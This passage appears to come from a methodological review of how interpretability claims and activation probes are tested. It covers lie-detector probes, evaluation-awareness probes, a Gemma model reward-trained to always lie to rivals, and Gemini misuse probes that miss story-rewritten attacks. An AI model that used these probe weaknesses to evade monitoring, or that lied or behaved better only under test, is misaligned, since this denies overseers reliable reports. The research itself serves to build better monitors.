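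Shares of variation don't have this problem, because one value can explain more of the differences between activations than another even when both are equally easy to read. Shalev Merin chose the new measure and its passing threshold before trying it on new controls. The measure passed in Qwen2.5-7B, with a ratio of 0.65, and in Mistral 7B, with 0.48. Mistral replaced a smaller Qwen model that solved 78% of the problems, below the 80% needed for a valid test.

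The new version still gives a positive result for values that are present but unused. Shalev Merin showed this by training five small transformers to add or subtract two numbers, pass over six filler tokens, and then combine the result with a third number. Interventions showed that the models used the intermediate result at the semicolon right after the first two numbers. The swap was positive there in all five models, but also at the fillers and every other position it could score. A separate probe could read the value at the fillers with 90% to 100% accuracy in four of the models, even though replacing it there did not change the answer. The swap measures how strongly activations vary with a value, and a leftover copy can vary just as strongly as one the model is about to use.

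### Replacing a value without replacing its inputs

To test whether the model uses a candidate value, the protocol applies a clamp, which replaces only the part of an activation that carries that value with the same part from a partner problem. Feucht and colleagues likewise replaced only part of an activation to move sums between prompts.

If the directions that carry the value also carry part of a copied digit, the clamp may change the answer by changing an input. Shalev Merin therefore first removes the directions that carry the copy. In one test with Qwen2.5-7B, a clamp that left the copy in place moved the intermediate value in 30% of pairs, which could easily have been mistaken for evidence of an early calculation. With the copy removed, the clamp moved the value in 2% of pairs. Replacing only the copied digit moved it in 96%.

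A clamp counts as evidence of use if it changes the output in at least 10 percentage points more pairs than a clamp in random directions does, and the confidence interval for that difference is above zero. Replacing the whole activation is a positive control. If that doesn't change the output, the position doesn't matter in that test, and clamping one value there can't reveal much.

The clamp also passed a test on a value that a pretrained model uses but never outputs. Shalev Merin asked Qwen2.5-7B for the capital of a given city's country. Replacing the directions for the country at the city's name made the model answer with the other country's capital in 79% of pairs. At the last token of the prompt, a simple readout identified the country with 92% to 100% accuracy from layer 12 onwards. Neither the clamp nor replacing the whole activation in those layers changed the answer there, so a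 readout can be nearly perfect at a position that has no effect on the answer.

The result for Ouro is unresolved because the effect was above chance but below the protocol's standard. The clamp for a + b moved the written digit in about 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for random directions and 91% for the answer's own directions.

Removing the copy can also remove much of the value when the two share directions. In one check on the small transformers, the removal left only 26% to 44% of the value's directions, and the clamp then detected use of the value in three of the five models. When the clamp detects no use, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the value, unless enough of the value remains.

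### Moving an operation into another prompt

A wrong-operation control can be an intervention. If a part of the model carries the instruction to add, then moving its state from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt should make the model add. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) tested this on attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer, in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

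His clearest example is a head in the first layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that matters for questions about clock times. Removing it together with four other heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875 on these questions, but by at most 0.486 on other kinds. With this head removed, restoring its activity while the model processed the prompt repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring it only during the answer repaired 6%. A simple probe could also identify the type of task from the selected heads. These results suggest, but don't establish, that the head signals which operation the model should carry out.

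Suppose the source prompt asks for the time 3 hours after 4 o'clock, and the target prompt asks for the time 3 hours before it. If the head carries the operation, moving its state from source to target should make 7 o'clock more likely. In Quirke's test, moving the head's state from addition prompts to subtraction prompts raised the log-probability of the source answer by 1.209, making it about 3.4 times as likely. But moving the state between prompts that worded the same computation differently raised it by 1.338, making the source answer about 3.8 times as likely. This control had no change of operation to transfer, so the rise of 1.209 is not evidence that the head carried addition.

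Other candidate answers also became more likely, including ones in an impossible format, so the head's state seems to carry broad information about the source prompt. Quirke gives no confidence intervals for these comparisons. The difference between 1.209 and 1.338 may be noise, but his argument only requires that the control's effect is not clearly smaller.

Same-answer controls use two prompts that ask for different computations but have the same answer, such as the gcd of 84 and 36 and the remainder when 84 is divided by 36. If moving the state between these prompts has as much effect as moving it between prompts with different answers, the state may carry something about the answer instead of the operation. In another Qwen head, Quirke found a group of directions related to questions such as which number is largest. Amplifying the difference between prompts along these directions raised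 the log-probability of the source answer by up to 0.222. However, the log-probability changed by similar amounts in same-answer controls, and the intervention changed none of the answers on ten prompts chosen because the model was nearly undecided.

Quirke ran the full set of transfer tests on roughly 8 of 15 combinations of model and task. Eight of the heads or head groups he reports in detail matter mainly while the model processes the prompt, and none of these eight transferred an operation cleanly.

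### Positive controls for the transfer test

These failures would mean little if the method could never transfer an operation, so Quirke tried it in two settings where he expected it to work. In one, he averaged activations from worked examples to get a direction for a comparison task. Adding it to Qwen's activations on prompts that did not specify the task raised the success rate from 26.7% to 80.0%. But when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite comparison, adding the same direction never changed the answer. The real transfer tests also require overriding the prompt's instruction, because the subtraction prompt already specifies subtraction.

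In the other setting, he trained a tiny transformer from three different random starts to add and subtract single digits. One of the three models developed a compact internal state for the operation. In that model, the intervention raised how often it gave the other operation's answer from 4% to 94%. With the strongest random control, the rate was 33%. The other two models did not develop a strong state of this kind, so he could not use them to test the method.

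Neither setting involves an attention head that overrides an explicit instruction in a large model. Quirke therefore does not conclude that the large models lack a transferable state for the operation, which could lie in the MLPs or in several heads together. He also tried to switch the inner operation in problems such as (a + b) × c by intervening along a direction from which a probe could easily read the operation. The model gave the other operation's answer in 0 of 32 attempts each way. That direction is therefore unlikely to have a large effect, but one of the two interventions barely changed the model's output, and he ran no positive control at the same layer.

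Some models apply an operation to an edited state. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) studies a model that tracks a state through a series of moves. As an example with ordinary numbers, suppose researchers replace a state of 5 with 8 just before an instruction to add 3. If the model then outputs 11, it has applied the instruction to the new state. If the edit had only inserted a ready-made answer, the model would output that answer whatever the instruction was. The actual moves came from two small mathematical groups, Q8 and D8. In Q8, the model's output matched the current move on 80% of items and the inserted answer on 20%. It matched the current move more often in D8.

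### A readable quotient that the answer does not take from that position

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, kept the numbers fixed and changed the task in a setting where they knew the formula. They trained small transformers to convert a number N to base B and report the digit in position D, counting from zero on the right:

answer = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

For N = 255 and B = 16, the digits in positions 0 and 1 are both 15. A patch between the prompts for these two digits could not reveal anything, so the researchers used only pairs with different answers. The models solved 99.83% of new problems.

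The formula suggests that the model first computes B^D and then the quotient N / B^D. Linear probes seemed to support this, since at the token for D they recovered B^D almost perfectly and explained 96% of the variation in the quotient. But probes could also recover much of this information from the same networks before training, when the models could not do the task. A linear formula using only N, B and D explained just 50% of the variation in the quotient, so the probes did more than pick up a simple correlation with the inputs. Even an untrained network can combine its inputs in ways that make such values easier for a probe to recover.

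Darade and Thorat then tested what the answer positions receive from the token for D. In every layer, they replaced what attention carries from that token to those positions with the corresponding information from another prompt. Each of these prompts differed from the original in only one of the three inputs.

| What differed in the other prompt | Original answer | Other prompt's answer |
|---|---|---|
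| N, the number | 100% | 0% |
| B, the base | 100% | 0% |
| D, the requested digit | 0% | 99.84% |

If the route had carried a quotient that the model used, changing N or B should have changed the answer. Only changing D did, so the route was telling the answer positions which digit to report, even though a probe at the same token could decode the quotient. The answer positions received N and B mostly by separate routes, and may still compute the quotient themselves once they have all three inputs.

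## Distractors and matched formats

Some hard negatives keep the context in which a process usually appears but remove the process itself. For example, a multiplication often appears among other numbers, and a test question often comes with four lettered options. Rune's calculator did not fire on any of its 600 negatives with many numbers, but a gate that never fires on prompts with more than two numbers would also pass this test. To detect such a gate, researchers also have to add extra numbers to true cases, where it should fire.

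### Extra numbers in true requests

The true requests that Videla published as examples contain no numbers except the two operands. "What is the remainder when 7696 is divided by 5130?" is typical. His plan also includes true requests with distractors (irrelevant numbers or text) before, between and after the operands. But his article reports accuracy only by operation, so Rune could do worse with distractors in one of these positions without the results showing it.

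A suite needs all three positions because a simple rule for finding the operands can work at one and fail at the others.

| Extra numbers | Prompt | First two numbers | Last two numbers | First and last number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Room 12 has 60 lamps. What is 84 times 37? | wrong | right | wrong |
| Between | What is 84, the number of chairs in room 12, times 37? | wrong | wrong | right |
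| After | What is 84 times 37? Room 12 has 60 lamps. | right | wrong | wrong |

All three rules find the right operands in "What is 84 times 37?", and each also passes at one of the three positions. The effect of position also depends on where a detector reads, because numbers after the operands can change the activations at the end of the prompt but not at the operands.

Distractors also affect how well models do their task. *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* (2026) tested a classifier that reads a whole text in one pass. Adding 800 tokens of office boilerplate to the relevant passage lowered accuracy from 79% to 52%. Accuracy was 62% with the passage at the start, 51% with it at the end and 42% with it in the middle. Encyclopedia sentences lowered accuracy slightly less than boilerplate did, while material from other tasks, which looked like the classifier's usual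 input, lowered it more.

A distractor's wording can matter as much as its position. *The Readout Shortcut* (2026) inserted a wrong number into written-out solutions to arithmetic problems, after the step that contains the answer. Models with 1 to 3 billion parameters gave the wrong number as their answer about 90% of the time. When the number was inserted alone, without words that made it look like an answer, the copying rates fell to 45% and 26%. Some distractors should therefore be worded like answers, such as "The total was 60".

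A distractor can turn a true case into a negative. According to *Lost in the Noise* (2026), unrelated chat caused the largest loss of accuracy when it came after the question, because models tended to reply to the last message. A model that replies to the chat may never multiply 84 by 37, in which case a multiplication detector should not fire. The easiest way to confirm that a prompt is still a true case is to check that the model outputs the correct product.

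*Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) separates these factors by varying one at a time, such as the number of distractors or their similarity to the target problem. The target's position is random, but its relative position stays the same across the conditions being compared. To increase the number of distractors, the researchers add new ones to the existing set, so the comparison does not depend on drawing a new set.

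Distractors in training data need the same variety. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) argues that if distractors always appear in certain places, a model can learn to discount whatever is there. Training only on negatives causes a related problem, which *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (2024) describes for models that match images with captions. Models trained on altered captions that no longer fit the image learned to treat any alteration as an error, while a model trained only on altered captions that still fit learned to accept any alteration.

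### Crossing a state with a format

A suite that adds distractors to both true cases and negatives has a crossed design, meaning it contains every combination of a state and some feature of the surroundings. Here the state is whether the model multiplies, and the feature is whether there are distractors. Researchers can also cross a state with a whole text format.

Matched formats matter for claims about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. If models behave better during tests, the results overstate how safe they are in ordinary use. The usual evidence is a probe that separates benchmark questions from ordinary chat. But benchmark questions have a standard layout that chat messages lack, so the probe may only detect the layout.

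To separate the two, Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, crossed the context of a prompt with its format:

| | Test | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from the benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | ShareGPT requests, rewritten by a language model as multiple-choice questions or word problems |
| Free-form | First lines of dialogues from MuTual, a dataset for testing reasoning about dialogue | First messages from ShareGPT, a collection of users' chats with a language model |

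The probes read the activation at the last token of each prompt in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One probe was trained in the usual way, on the benchmark questions and the original ShareGPT messages, and the other was trained on all four cells. The benchmark questions tended to be longer, so Devbunova picked ShareGPT messages with a similar spread of lengths. The next table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests at layer 24.

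| Prompts | Intended label | Usual training | Training on all four cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | test | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Dialogue openings | test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Original ShareGPT messages | ordinary use | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewritten ShareGPT requests | ordinary use | 94.5% | 7.2% |

On the two cells it trained on, the usual probe looks almost perfect. The other two cells show that it follows the format. With all four, the influence of context and format can be calculated separately. If r is the share of prompts in a cell that a probe classifies as tests, then

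effect of context = ½ [r(benchmark, test) − r(benchmark, use) + r(free, test) − r(free, use)]

effect of format = ½ [r(benchmark, test) − r(free, test) + r(benchmark, use) − r(free, use)]

For the usual probe, the effect of context is 2 percentage points and the effect of format is 97. For the probe trained on all four cells, the effect of context is 96 points and the effect of format is 3.

Devbunova also rewrote ShareGPT messages in an academic tone without changing their layout. The usual probe classified almost none of these as tests, so it seems to respond to the template and not to formal language. Another check found that some of the rewritten requests used as negatives contained answers that the rewriting model had filled in. Before Devbunova removed these, the usual probe classified only 55% to 70% of the rewritten requests as tests, which hid part of its error.

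### Did the new training fix the probe?

The drop from 94.5% to 7.2% suggests that the second probe learned to detect the context, but it could also have learned to recognise the datasets. Both cells for ordinary use come from ShareGPT, and neither test cell does. The dialogue openings are also shorter than the other prompts, and a language model wrote the final text of all the rewritten requests. Devbunova held back 20% of the prompts for testing, but these came from the same sources as the training prompts, so a probe that recognised the sources would do equally well on them.

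A linear probe can easily do this. If the activations from the four cells form four clusters whose centres do not lie in a single plane, a linear score can take any four values at those centres. A probe can therefore learn any grouping of the cells, even a meaningless one that puts benchmark questions together with ordinary chat messages. Training a second probe on that grouping would be a simple control, much like Hewitt and Liang's random tags. If the second probe were as accurate as the first, the first probe's accuracy would be weak evidence that it detects tests.

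Devbunova tried both probes on 920 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, two datasets for testing model safety, and neither probe classified any of them as a test. Because these prompts come from tests, the new probe missed every one by the labels of the crossed design. This is consistent with the idea that it detects its training sources, although the model may not represent harmful requests as tests.

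*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer in the other direction, training probes on different prompts and applying them to Devbunova's dataset. In ten Gemma models, the AUROC at the best layer was between 0.63 and 0.75. The best layer was chosen from at least 25, and the average over layers was close to the chance level of 0.5, so this is at most a modest signal.

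One sparse autoencoder feature in a small Gemma model had an average activation of 12.3 on the benchmark questions, less than 2 on the rewritten requests and 0.04 on the dialogue openings. This feature distinguishes real benchmark questions from imitations without detecting tests in general. A probe could use features like it to recognise which source a text came from.

The labels are a separate problem because they depend on where a prompt came from, which the model may be unable to tell. The first line of a dialogue gives no sign of a test, while a request with four lettered options looks much like one. If the model took the dialogue for ordinary use and the request for a test, the usual probe was right about the model's state in both cases, and the new training made the probe wrong. Devbunova's results show that the usual probe cannot distinguish tests from prompts that look like tests,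 but it may still detect what the model takes to be a test.

A better check of the new training would use several sources for each cell and reserve some only for testing. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) tested their probes on a benchmark that was not in their calibration data, and the AUROC at the best layer was above 0.7 in all six models. But the ordinary prompts all came from one collection of chats, WildChat, so the probes may have separated WildChat from benchmarks.

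### Making a cue point the wrong way

A crossed design needs four kinds of prompt, but a reversed design needs only the two in which the cue is misleading. Two earlier prompts form such a pair for the word "times": the addition problem that mentions a gate open "at all times" and the multiplication problem that describes rows of seats without using the word. This pair distinguishes a detector of multiplication, which gets both prompts right, from a detector of the word, which gets both wrong.

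AUROC, the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative, with ties counting as half, is a natural measure for a reversed dataset. A detector that tracks the target has an AUROC near 1, one that follows the reversed cue has an AUROC near 0, and one that ignores both has an AUROC near 0.5.

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested probes meant to detect lies. They first collected 8,916 answers from three language models, which answered each question once as a helpful assistant and once in the role of someone with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. For example, when asked whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged on a film set, the assistant said no and the "staunch conspiracy theorist" said yes. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says by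 default, even if the model is playing a role.

In this dataset, every true answer follows the assistant prompt and every false answer follows a persona prompt. A probe that detected only the persona prompt would score perfectly. The researchers therefore made a second version, in which both answers to each question follow the same persona prompt. The prompt no longer predicts which answer is true, but two other cues now favor the false one. After the conspiracy theorist's prompt, the false answer is more likely than the true one, and it also fits the instruction to play the role. Either cue could explain a probe's poor score.

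Von Klinski and colleagues built three more datasets to test particular cues:

- **Likelihood.** Models usually find true answers more likely than false ones. Here, the prompt contains a quiz in which false answers earn points and most of the earlier answers are false. The next question is whether 11 is a prime number. "Yes" is true, but "No" is the likelier reply. In every pair in this dataset, the model gave the false answer the higher probability.
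- **Persona belief.** The model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt says that the reply may agree or disagree with her belief. The answer 42 is true but contradicts Nora, while 13 is false but agrees with her.
- **Instruction compliance.** The model has to put its answer in square brackets. For 7 + 6, the reply "(13)" is true but breaks the rule, and "[11]" is false but follows it. Other prompts require round brackets, so the shape of the brackets does not indicate which answer is true.

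### How the lie detectors did

The researchers tested eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions, and a new probe of their own. The table gives the AUROC for each on Llama 3.3 70B. It uses the study's names for the probes, most of which are named after their original developers.

| Probe | Training material | Separate prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
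|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks/Bürger Truth | true and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Marks/Bürger Lie | the same statements as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Goldowsky-Dill RepE | facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Goldowsky-Dill Roleplay | characters with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
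| Zou RepE | facts after instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Cooney DYL | replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Cundy DolusChat | true and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| MacDiarmid CP | yes and no to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| Goldowsky-Dill SD | yes and no to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
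| New probe | statements and questions with forced answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Each of the earlier probes failed at least one of the three tests for particular cues. Most had scored well with separate prompts, but some did much worse when both answers followed the same persona prompt. Cooney DYL fell from 0.901 to 0.328, possibly because the model would not have written the true answers after that prompt. To check this, the researchers also put both answers after the assistant prompt, where the model would not have written the false ones. Cooney DYL then scored 0.991, so unnatural text alone does not explain its failure.

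The compliance test was the hardest, and eight of the nine earlier versions scored below 0.4. A true answer in the wrong brackets is presumably less likely than a false one in the right brackets, so this test may reverse likelihood as well as compliance. But Marks/Bürger Lie and Cooney DYL both scored 1.000 on the likelihood test, so compliance better explains their results.

Goldowsky-Dill SD scored well on the compliance test (0.956), but it scored 0.196 with separate prompts and 0.000 on persona belief, where it ranked every false answer above every true one. A probe that follows a cue in the wrong direction can do well when the cue is reversed, so a test suite should pair a reversed dataset with an ordinary one.

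The three tests do not predict very well how a probe will do on the personas. Cundy DolusChat had the lowest compliance score of all, 0.032, but the best score of the earlier probes when both answers followed the persona prompt. Across the nine earlier versions, the rank correlation between these two scores is about −0.2, so versions that did better on compliance did not tend to do better on personas. The brackets may test compliance too narrowly to represent an instruction to play a role.

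On Gemma 4 31B, Cooney DYL passed all three tests with scores of at least 0.99, but it scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the persona prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that other misleading cues probably remain to be found.

The new probe was trained on true and false statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements, along with questions that reverse two of the cues. For instance, the model is instructed to answer "No" to every question, then asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. "Yes" is true, but it disobeys the instruction and is a very unlikely answer. The probe learns to classify "Yes" as the honest answer.

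The perfect scores for likelihood and compliance are unsurprising because the training reversed the same cues, and a test provides weaker evidence once a detector has trained on that kind of negative. The persona results are better evidence. Marks/Bürger Lie, which has nearly the same training data but no forced answers, scored 0.885 with the shared persona prompt, compared with 0.976 for the new probe. A version of the new probe without the chemical elements did almost as well, so the extra subject does not explain the gain. On Gemma 3 27B, the new probe averaged 0.900 across the personas but scored only 0.693 for a wizard from the Harry Potter world.

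### When two labels never disagree

The usual training for evaluation awareness has an extreme form of the problem with cues. Every test in the training data has a benchmark format and no ordinary message does, so the labels "test" and "benchmark format" apply to exactly the same examples. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this perfect aliasing and studies it in a simple game.

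The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user then asks for it. The model should report the true bit to an ally and the opposite bit to a rival. Each prompt uses a new pair of letters for the two values, so that neither value always goes with the same letter. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to detect the true bit, using only conversations with allies. In these conversations, the true bit always equals the bit the model should report, so training on either label gives the same probe. Its accuracy on new conversations with allies therefore can't show which of the two it detects.

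With rivals, the two labels are always opposite. If s is the probe's score, y is the true bit and 1 − y is the required answer, then

AUROC(s, 1 − y) = 1 − AUROC(s, y)

Swapping the labels turns every correctly ranked pair into an incorrectly ranked one, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth has an AUROC of 0.994 for the required answer. Someone who thinks of it as a truth probe might misread the 0.006 as evidence that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

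Jayabahu found almost exactly this result in a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned through rewards to always lie to rivals. At the final layer, a probe trained only on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit when the user was a rival. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations, so the true bit was still decodable. The second probe also had about twice as much training data, which may account for part of the difference, and nobody has compared the probes with equal amounts of data.

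Aliasing does not determine which of the two labels a probe will follow. Jayabahu compared two probes on Llama-3.1-8B, both trained only on conversations with allies but with different instructions in the system prompt. Both were 100% accurate on new conversations with allies. On the same conversations with rivals, one had an AUROC of 0.080 for the true bit and the other 0.986. Anyone who retrains a probe for each new prompt could mistake such a difference for a change in the model. Over 14 prompts, the retrained probes ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while one fixed probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000.

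Training the probe on conversations with both allies and rivals makes the true bit and the required answer disagree in half of the cases, much as a crossed design does. The true bit equals the required answer for allies and its opposite for rivals. A weighted sum of the required answer and the user's identity can't capture that, just as a weighted sum of two digits can't capture whether their total is even, so the activations must contain something beyond those two features.

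When the prompt states the bit, a probe that decodes it could be detecting a copy. In another version of the game, the model has to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. A probe in Gemma-2-9B could decode a stated bit by layer 4, but on the inferred bit it stayed at chance up to layer 16, then rose to 1.000. This is evidence against direct copying when the bit is inferred, but none of the models that had to infer the bit lied reliably, so the main result still rests on stated bits.

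A perfect readout also doesn't prove that the model uses the bit. When Jayabahu added the second probe's direction to the activations of the Gemma model that always lied, at most 2 in 1,000 answers became truthful.

The second probe also needs conversations in which researchers already know that the model is lying. They may not have any if they want to monitor a model that nobody has caught lying yet.

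## What zero false fires says about the error rate

*Goal B3 Independent Hard-Negative Summary* reports zero false fires on the 10,200 negatives in Rune's suite. This limits how high the error rate can plausibly be, but it doesn't show that the rate is zero. A detector that fires on 1 in 20,000 negatives would still have about a 60% chance of not firing on any of the 10,200. How tight the limit is depends heavily on how much the prompts differ from one another.

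### An upper bound from zero

Suppose that the true false-fire rate is p and that the N prompts are independent, meaning that the result on one prompt does not change the odds on another. The chance of no fires at all is then (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

If the error rate were above this bound, more than 95% of suites of this size would contain at least one fire. The bound is roughly 3/N, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

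Drug researchers use the same approximation, the rule of three, when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. For 99% confidence, the constant is about 4.6 instead of 3.

The bound is 0.03% for Rune's 10,200 negatives and 0.5% for the 600 of them with many distracting numbers. These figures are compatible because a detector that fired on 0.5% of the distractor prompts and never on the others would have an overall rate of 0.03%. The overall bound applies only to the mixture of prompts that Videla chose, so someone who expects mostly distractor prompts should use 0.5%.

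The *Goal B3 Final Frozen Preregistration* allowed an observed false-fire rate of at most 1%. Showing that the true rate is below 1% takes 299 independent prompts with no fires. Rune's suite has far more prompts than that, but they may not be independent.

### Prompts that share a template

A program can produce 250 prompts by putting 250 pairs of numbers into the template 'She wrote "a × b" on the board and went to lunch. Where did she go?' If the detector does not fire on 84 × 37, it probably won't fire on 62 × 49 either, because the rest of the prompt is the same. The later prompts therefore add little to what the first one showed.

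Statisticians describe this with a within-group correlation, ρ. At ρ = 0, a fire on one prompt is no guide to the others from its template. At ρ = 1, the detector fires on all of them or on none. If σ² is the variance of a single result, the average over m prompts from one template has the variance

(1/m²) × [mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²] = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in the last brackets is the amount by which the correlation multiplies the variance. Dividing the number of prompts by this factor gives the effective sample size, the number of independent prompts that would be equally informative.

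The plan and the summaries do not state how many templates Rune's suite contains or how strongly the results within a template are correlated. The group sizes and correlations in this table are therefore only illustrations:

| Illustrative assumption | Effective number of prompts | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,200 prompts independent | 10,200 | 0.03% |
| Groups of 250, correlation 0.01 | 2,923 | 0.10% |
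| Groups of 250, correlation 0.1 | 394 | 0.76% |
| Groups of 250, correlation 0.5 | 81 | 3.6% |
| 12 independent templates, correlation 1 | 12 | 22% |

With groups of 250, the bound passes Videla's ceiling of 1% once the correlation exceeds about 0.13.

The effective sample size is only a rough guide when there are no fires, because the same correlation can arise in different ways. The 0.76% figure fits a detector that is safe on most templates but fires on about 11% of prompts from a few bad ones. A suite with 250 prompts from a bad template would almost certainly produce at least one fire, so the remaining uncertainty is about how many bad templates the suite left out. If the fire rate instead varies more smoothly across templates, following a beta distribution, a correlation of 0.1 gives a bound of only about 0.24%.

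Researchers can't estimate the correlation from a suite with no fires, because every result is the same. They could lower the threshold until the detector fires on a few percent of the negatives, then check whether those fires come from a handful of templates. The correlation may differ at the original threshold, but this check is better than assuming it is zero.

Adding numbers to the same templates soon stops helping. With 41 groups and a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size can't exceed about 410, however many prompts each group contains. Ten prompts per group already give about 216. Adding new templates helps much more, because doubling the number of groups doubles the effective sample size.

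A report on a suite should therefore give the number of templates as well as prompts. GSM-Symbolic, a set of school math problems discussed in ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, has 100 templates with 50 questions each. For a detector that fired on none of the questions, the upper bound on the error rate would be 0.06% if all 5,000 questions were independent, but 3% if only the 100 templates were.

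### New prompts and new families

These bounds assume that future prompts come from the same source as the tested ones. A new quoted sum from a known template meets this condition reasonably well. A new family by the same author is a harder test, and one by someone trying to break the detector is usually harder still.

To estimate the error on new families, researchers have to treat the family as the unit. They can leave each family out of the fitting in turn and test the detector on it. If the detector passed on all six families, and they were a random sample of the families the author might write, up to 39% of those families could make it fire. Lowering this bound to 5% would take 59 families. Authors don't pick families at random, so these figures are optimistic.

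In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind show how much a new kind of input can matter. They built probes that read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their work informed the probes Google now uses in its public Gemini products. They report hard negatives separately from ordinary traffic. Experts selected and labeled the short ones, which are harmless security questions such as how the 2017 Equifax breach exploited a software vulnerability. The others are synthetic conversations that resemble a gradual attack but never become malicious.

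The first four columns of figures give false-fire rates, and the last gives the miss rate for attacks hidden in long prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash appears as a comparison because it was prompted to classify the text directly.

| Classifier | Ordinary, short | Hard negatives, short | Hard negatives, multi-turn | Ordinary, long | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.71% | 11.48% | 1.23% | 3.03% |
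| Attention probe | 0.3% | 10.07% | 3.28% | 0.0% | 87.88% |
| MultiMax probe, 20 heads | 1.12% | 6.04% | 9.84% | 82.14% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.09% | 19.67% | 0.7% | 6.06% |

The probe the researchers selected for further experiments fired on short hard negatives almost ten times as often as on ordinary short requests. Its training data included other short hard negatives and hard-negative conversations, so these are error rates on new examples of familiar kinds. The reported percentages are consistent with 10 fires on 149 short prompts and 7 on 61 conversations. With counts this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 12% for short prompts and from 5% to 22% for conversations.

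The MultiMax probe did worst on long prompts, which were missing from its training data. These prompts contained ordinary coding requests from the short test set, surrounded by related code, and averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They were not written to cause false fires, but the false-fire rate rose from 1.12% to 82.14%. The probe adds up the highest token score from each of its 20 heads, so a longer text has more chances to produce a high score.

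The attention probe fails in the opposite way. It did not fire on any of the harmless long prompts, but it missed 88% of the attacks in long prompts. It takes a weighted average over the whole text, which probably dilutes the signal from a short harmful passage.

Detection is harder when an opponent chooses prompts to exploit the detector's weaknesses. Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite attacks as stories, and used another model to check that Gemini's responses were still harmful. The selected probe missed 42.46% of these attacks, compared with 8.58% of the plain short ones. It missed only 2.41% of attacks altered with published jailbreaks (known tricks for getting past a model's safeguards), so an unfamiliar kind of attack is not always harder to detect. These figures cover only missed attacks; Kramár and colleagues did not search for harmless prompts that set off the probe.

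A sceptic of a claim about computation will look for counterexamples, as the language model did in Ma and colleagues' search. A low average false-fire rate gives little protection against a long search. If independent attempts each have a 0.03% chance of causing a false fire, 10,000 attempts have a 95% chance of causing at least one.

Once researchers have used a family to train a detector or set its threshold, that family no longer tests how the detector would do against such an opponent. Suppose an early version fires on quoted sums, and its developer trains it on more of them or raises the threshold until it stops firing. No fires on the next 1,000 quoted sums would show that the repair worked. But an opponent would look for cases the repair did not cover, such as a sum in a song title or a file name. Once the developer fixes those too, the next test needs a new family.

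### Moving the threshold

Raising a detector's threshold can only remove fires, so the false-fire rate and the hit rate each fall or stay the same. The detector's purpose determines how many missed cases are acceptable to avoid one false fire.

Kramár and colleagues set the threshold on a separate validation set, which contained short attacks and ordinary short requests. If F is the share of ordinary requests on which the probe fires and M is the share of attacks it misses, they chose the threshold with the lowest value of

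(50F + 5M) / 55

An increase of 0.1 percentage points in F therefore counts as much as an increase of 1 point in M. Hard negatives have a weight of only 2 in the full formula. They were not in the validation set, so they affected the probes' ranking on the test data but not the thresholds.

The researchers first gave missed attacks a weight of 1. They changed it to 5 because too many attacks were getting through, and published the results for both weights. The table shows the type of probe selected under each weight.

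| Test prompts | Misses weighted 1 | Misses weighted 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests: fires | 0.21% | 0.7% |
| Short hard negatives: fires | 2.01% | 6.71% |
| Multi-turn hard negatives: fires | 1.64% | 11.48% |
| Short attacks: missed | 16.71% | 8.58% |
| Multi-turn attacks: missed | 39.38% | 26.25% |
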